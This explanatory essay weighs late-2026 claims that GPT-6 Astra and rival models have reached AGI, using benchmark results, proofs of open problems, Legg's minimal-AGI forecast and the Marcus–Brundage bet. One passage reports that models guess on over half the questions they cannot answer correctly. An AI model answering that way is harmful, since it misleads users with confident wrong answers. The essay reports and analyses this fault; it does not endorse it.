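OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the graphics processors that run such models, as reported in The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).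 He had made the same claim once before that year, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. Huang's company made the chips used to train Astra, so he had a commercial reason to praise it.

Neither man defined AGI or named a test for it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

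The research firm Forrester quoted that reply in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and sided with Huang, but it used its own definition. Forrester's "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is much less than the framework requires for Level 2.

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

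### Test results and human baselines

The table gives the main results for Astra. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What it measures | Score | Human baseline given with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% in the standard setup; 99.9% when the model's reasoning state is kept between requests | About 500 members of the public |
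| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 97.6% | None |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using computer software, with credit for partly finished tasks | 72.6% | None |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | None |

The framework ranks systems by their percentile relative to people, which a raw score alone doesn't show. Astra is already Competent at the tasks in AutomationBench if the median office worker would score 35%, but far below that level if the median worker would score 90%.

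ARC-AGI-3 is the only one of the four tests that allows a direct comparison with people. For each level of each game, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions used by the players who completed it. Astra, with its reasoning state preserved, used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels.

The comparison sets a higher bar than it seems to, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. About a dozen people tried each game, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that nine finished the game labelled tu93 but only two finished sp80. Astra is clearly better at these games than a typical person. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

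OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on competing models, combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The current version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed closely with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

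The index compares models with one another, not with people, so it cannot place them on the framework's scale. It can also miss large changes. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an earlier version of the index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), although OpenAI reported that scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 99.9% between the two models.

### Performance: proofs of open problems

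The best evidence for high performance comes from mathematics. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

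Released models have also produced new results. For more than a decade, the best proven result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

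In mathematical research, then, the best systems outperform at least 99% of skilled adults, which is the standard for Level 4. But under the framework, this would cover only a few of the many tasks used to judge generality. Chess programs similarly passed the best human players decades ago without becoming more general.

### Generality: four weaker areas

**Computer use.** OpenAI's 72.6% score for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Because unfinished tasks earn partial credit, Astra may have completed fewer than 72.6% of them. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench shows a weakness, but one that is shrinking quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%.

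**Learning that lasts.** Astra learned the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as it played, but Forrester points out that it loses what it learned when the session ends. A person can usually still play a game days after learning it. Brockman argued that a system can remember things by writing them down, and that it matters little whether its memories are in notes or in the model's weights. The framework supports him on this because it focuses on capabilities.

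However, Astra's notes did not work well enough. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, as in the standard setup, its best score was 37 points lower than when it could also keep its reasoning. A job that takes months to learn would presumably depend on such notes far more than a short game does.

**Visual reasoning.** GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about one standard deviation below the human average. Because the puzzles are grids, the result does not show whether Astra could tell which of two cars in a photo is bigger. On Artificial Analysis's preview of a robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The firm is adding harder tasks because these models can now do most of the basic ones.

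**Knowing what one does not know.** Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and records how often they guess when they lack the right answer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases at its highest effort setting, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%.

The rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 59% of the rest, it would be wrong on about 24% of all questions. That would be a serious fault in an assistant, and "Levels of AGI" calls knowing when to ask for help a prerequisite for generality. But people also bluff, and Artificial Analysis gives no human rate for comparison.

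### Emerging, Competent and minimal AGI

The leading systems are at least Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues gave that rating to the ChatGPT of 2023, and today's systems are far better at tasks such as mathematics and coding.

Whether the systems of late 2026 are Competent AGI depends on the pass mark, which the framework does not set. If a system only has to match the median skilled adult on more than half of cognitive tasks, the best ones may well qualify already. If it has to do so on 90% of them, or if metacognitive tasks are compulsory, they probably do not, given their gaps in computer use and lasting learning. Nobody can say for certain, because the necessary tests do not exist. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure AI systems'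 cognitive abilities.

The leading systems do not appear to be minimal AGI. That standard is the strictest about everyday failures, and in September Legg and his fellow directors at the DeepMind Institute wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks. Legg has not said publicly that newer models changed his mind. He raised his forecast to 65% on 25 November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, but he would have given a much higher figure if he thought minimal AGI had already arrived.

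Other observers consider the newest models close to AGI. The business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What a fair decision needs

**One system or several.** The AGI Society objected to crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model had found it. Meeting the threshold could depend on whether models are counted separately or together. If three models each fail a different fifth of the tasks, each passes 80%, but a tester who picks the best model for every task would report 100%. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools and other AI systems it can call. By that rule, three models in one product could count as a single system, but only if the product itself chose which of them to use.

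ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code, but warned that the human players had no such help. Comparing their scores would break Burnell and colleagues' rule that both sides get the same tools. Astra's 99.9% score allows a fairer comparison, because the extra help behind that score mainly let Astra keep its reasoning between moves, as people do. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

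Passing would also be much easier if the rules let a system keep its best result from several attempts. On a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

**Unreleased and restricted models.** Under the framework's principle of potential over deployment, an unreleased model should count, and safeguards should not disqualify a model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos, for approved organisations. If Fable refuses a task that Mythos can do, the underlying model still has the ability.

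But outsiders cannot check a model they cannot use. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was more capable than Astra, but outsiders can learn little from its published proof about how well it handles everyday tasks. A fair rule would count an unreleased model only if its developer gave independent testers full access.

Most of the people who have given verdicts so far have a stake in the answer. Huang sells chips, Brockman runs a company that sells models, and Marcus has a bet on AI progress. Legg wrote the definition of minimal AGI and can best explain what he meant by it, but he would be a poor judge of whether a system meets it, because he also made the forecast and works for a competitor of OpenAI. A panel with no stake in the result would be better, if somebody appointed it and set its tasks and pass mark before the results were known.

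The system has to exist by 31 December 2027, but the judges could not finish testing one completed that December until 2028, because the search for failures in Legg's test takes at least a month. They would need to test a frozen copy. Otherwise its developer could fix each weakness as the judges found it, and the system that passed would not be the one that existed at the deadline.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

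Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have already agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, the same deadline as Legg's. They set the pass mark at eight tasks and said that reaching it would be strong evidence of generality.

Some of the tasks are close to what current systems can do. One is to convert any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, which Claude Fable 5.2 did for one proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game, which resembles ARC-AGI-3. Others include following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases.

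Three of the tasks are much harder: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still need to do one of these to reach eight. Hardly anyone could meet that standard, so the list is a better test of full AGI than of minimal AGI. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

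Ten tasks are also too few to establish generality. Morris and colleagues wrote that passing all five tasks on an earlier list by Marcus might not be enough to show that a system was an AGI, though failing some of them might show that it was not.

### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

Some critics object that AGI is too vague a term for any forecast of it to be resolved, since people who disagree about what counts as AGI will also disagree about whether it has arrived. The dispute over whether Gato fulfilled Legg's "proto-AGI" prediction lends the objection some support. So do the claims of September 2026, when people with access to the same model reached opposite conclusions.

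The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that the vagueness of a destination matters only once one is near it. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London needs to know exactly where London begins only when they are in the outer suburbs and have to say whether they have arrived.

This is a good defence of Legg's early forecasts but a poor one of his November 2026 forecast. In 2011 he was looking about sixteen years ahead, and a disagreement over the threshold that moved the date by two years would have made little difference to anyone's plans. By November 2026 the deadline was thirteen months away, so the same disagreement could decide whether he was right. The threshold's vagueness will not matter if, by the end of 2027, systems either pass on every reasonable reading or still have failures that nobody could overlook. Otherwise, the result will depend on who judges and by what rule.

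### Scoring the forecast

Even with an agreed verdict, a forecast given as a probability is not simply right or wrong. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if minimal AGI arrives in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |

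Raising his forecast to 65% could improve Legg's score by 0.1275 or worsen it by 0.1725. The change lowers his expected score, which is an improvement, only if the true probability is above 57.5%. Forecasts further from 50% risk a worse score. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". If the Navier–Stokes proof counts as the solution, his forecast scores about 0.86.

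A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so one outcome cannot show that the forecast was well judged. The usual check is to collect many 50% forecasts and see whether about half of the events occurred. Legg has repeated his forecast for years, but it concerns a single event, so the repetitions cannot be used for this check.

The choice of threshold now also affects Legg's score. His old forecast scores 0.25 whether a panel decides that minimal AGI arrived in time or that it did not. His new one scores 0.1225 if the panel decides that it did and 0.4225 if the panel decides that it did not.
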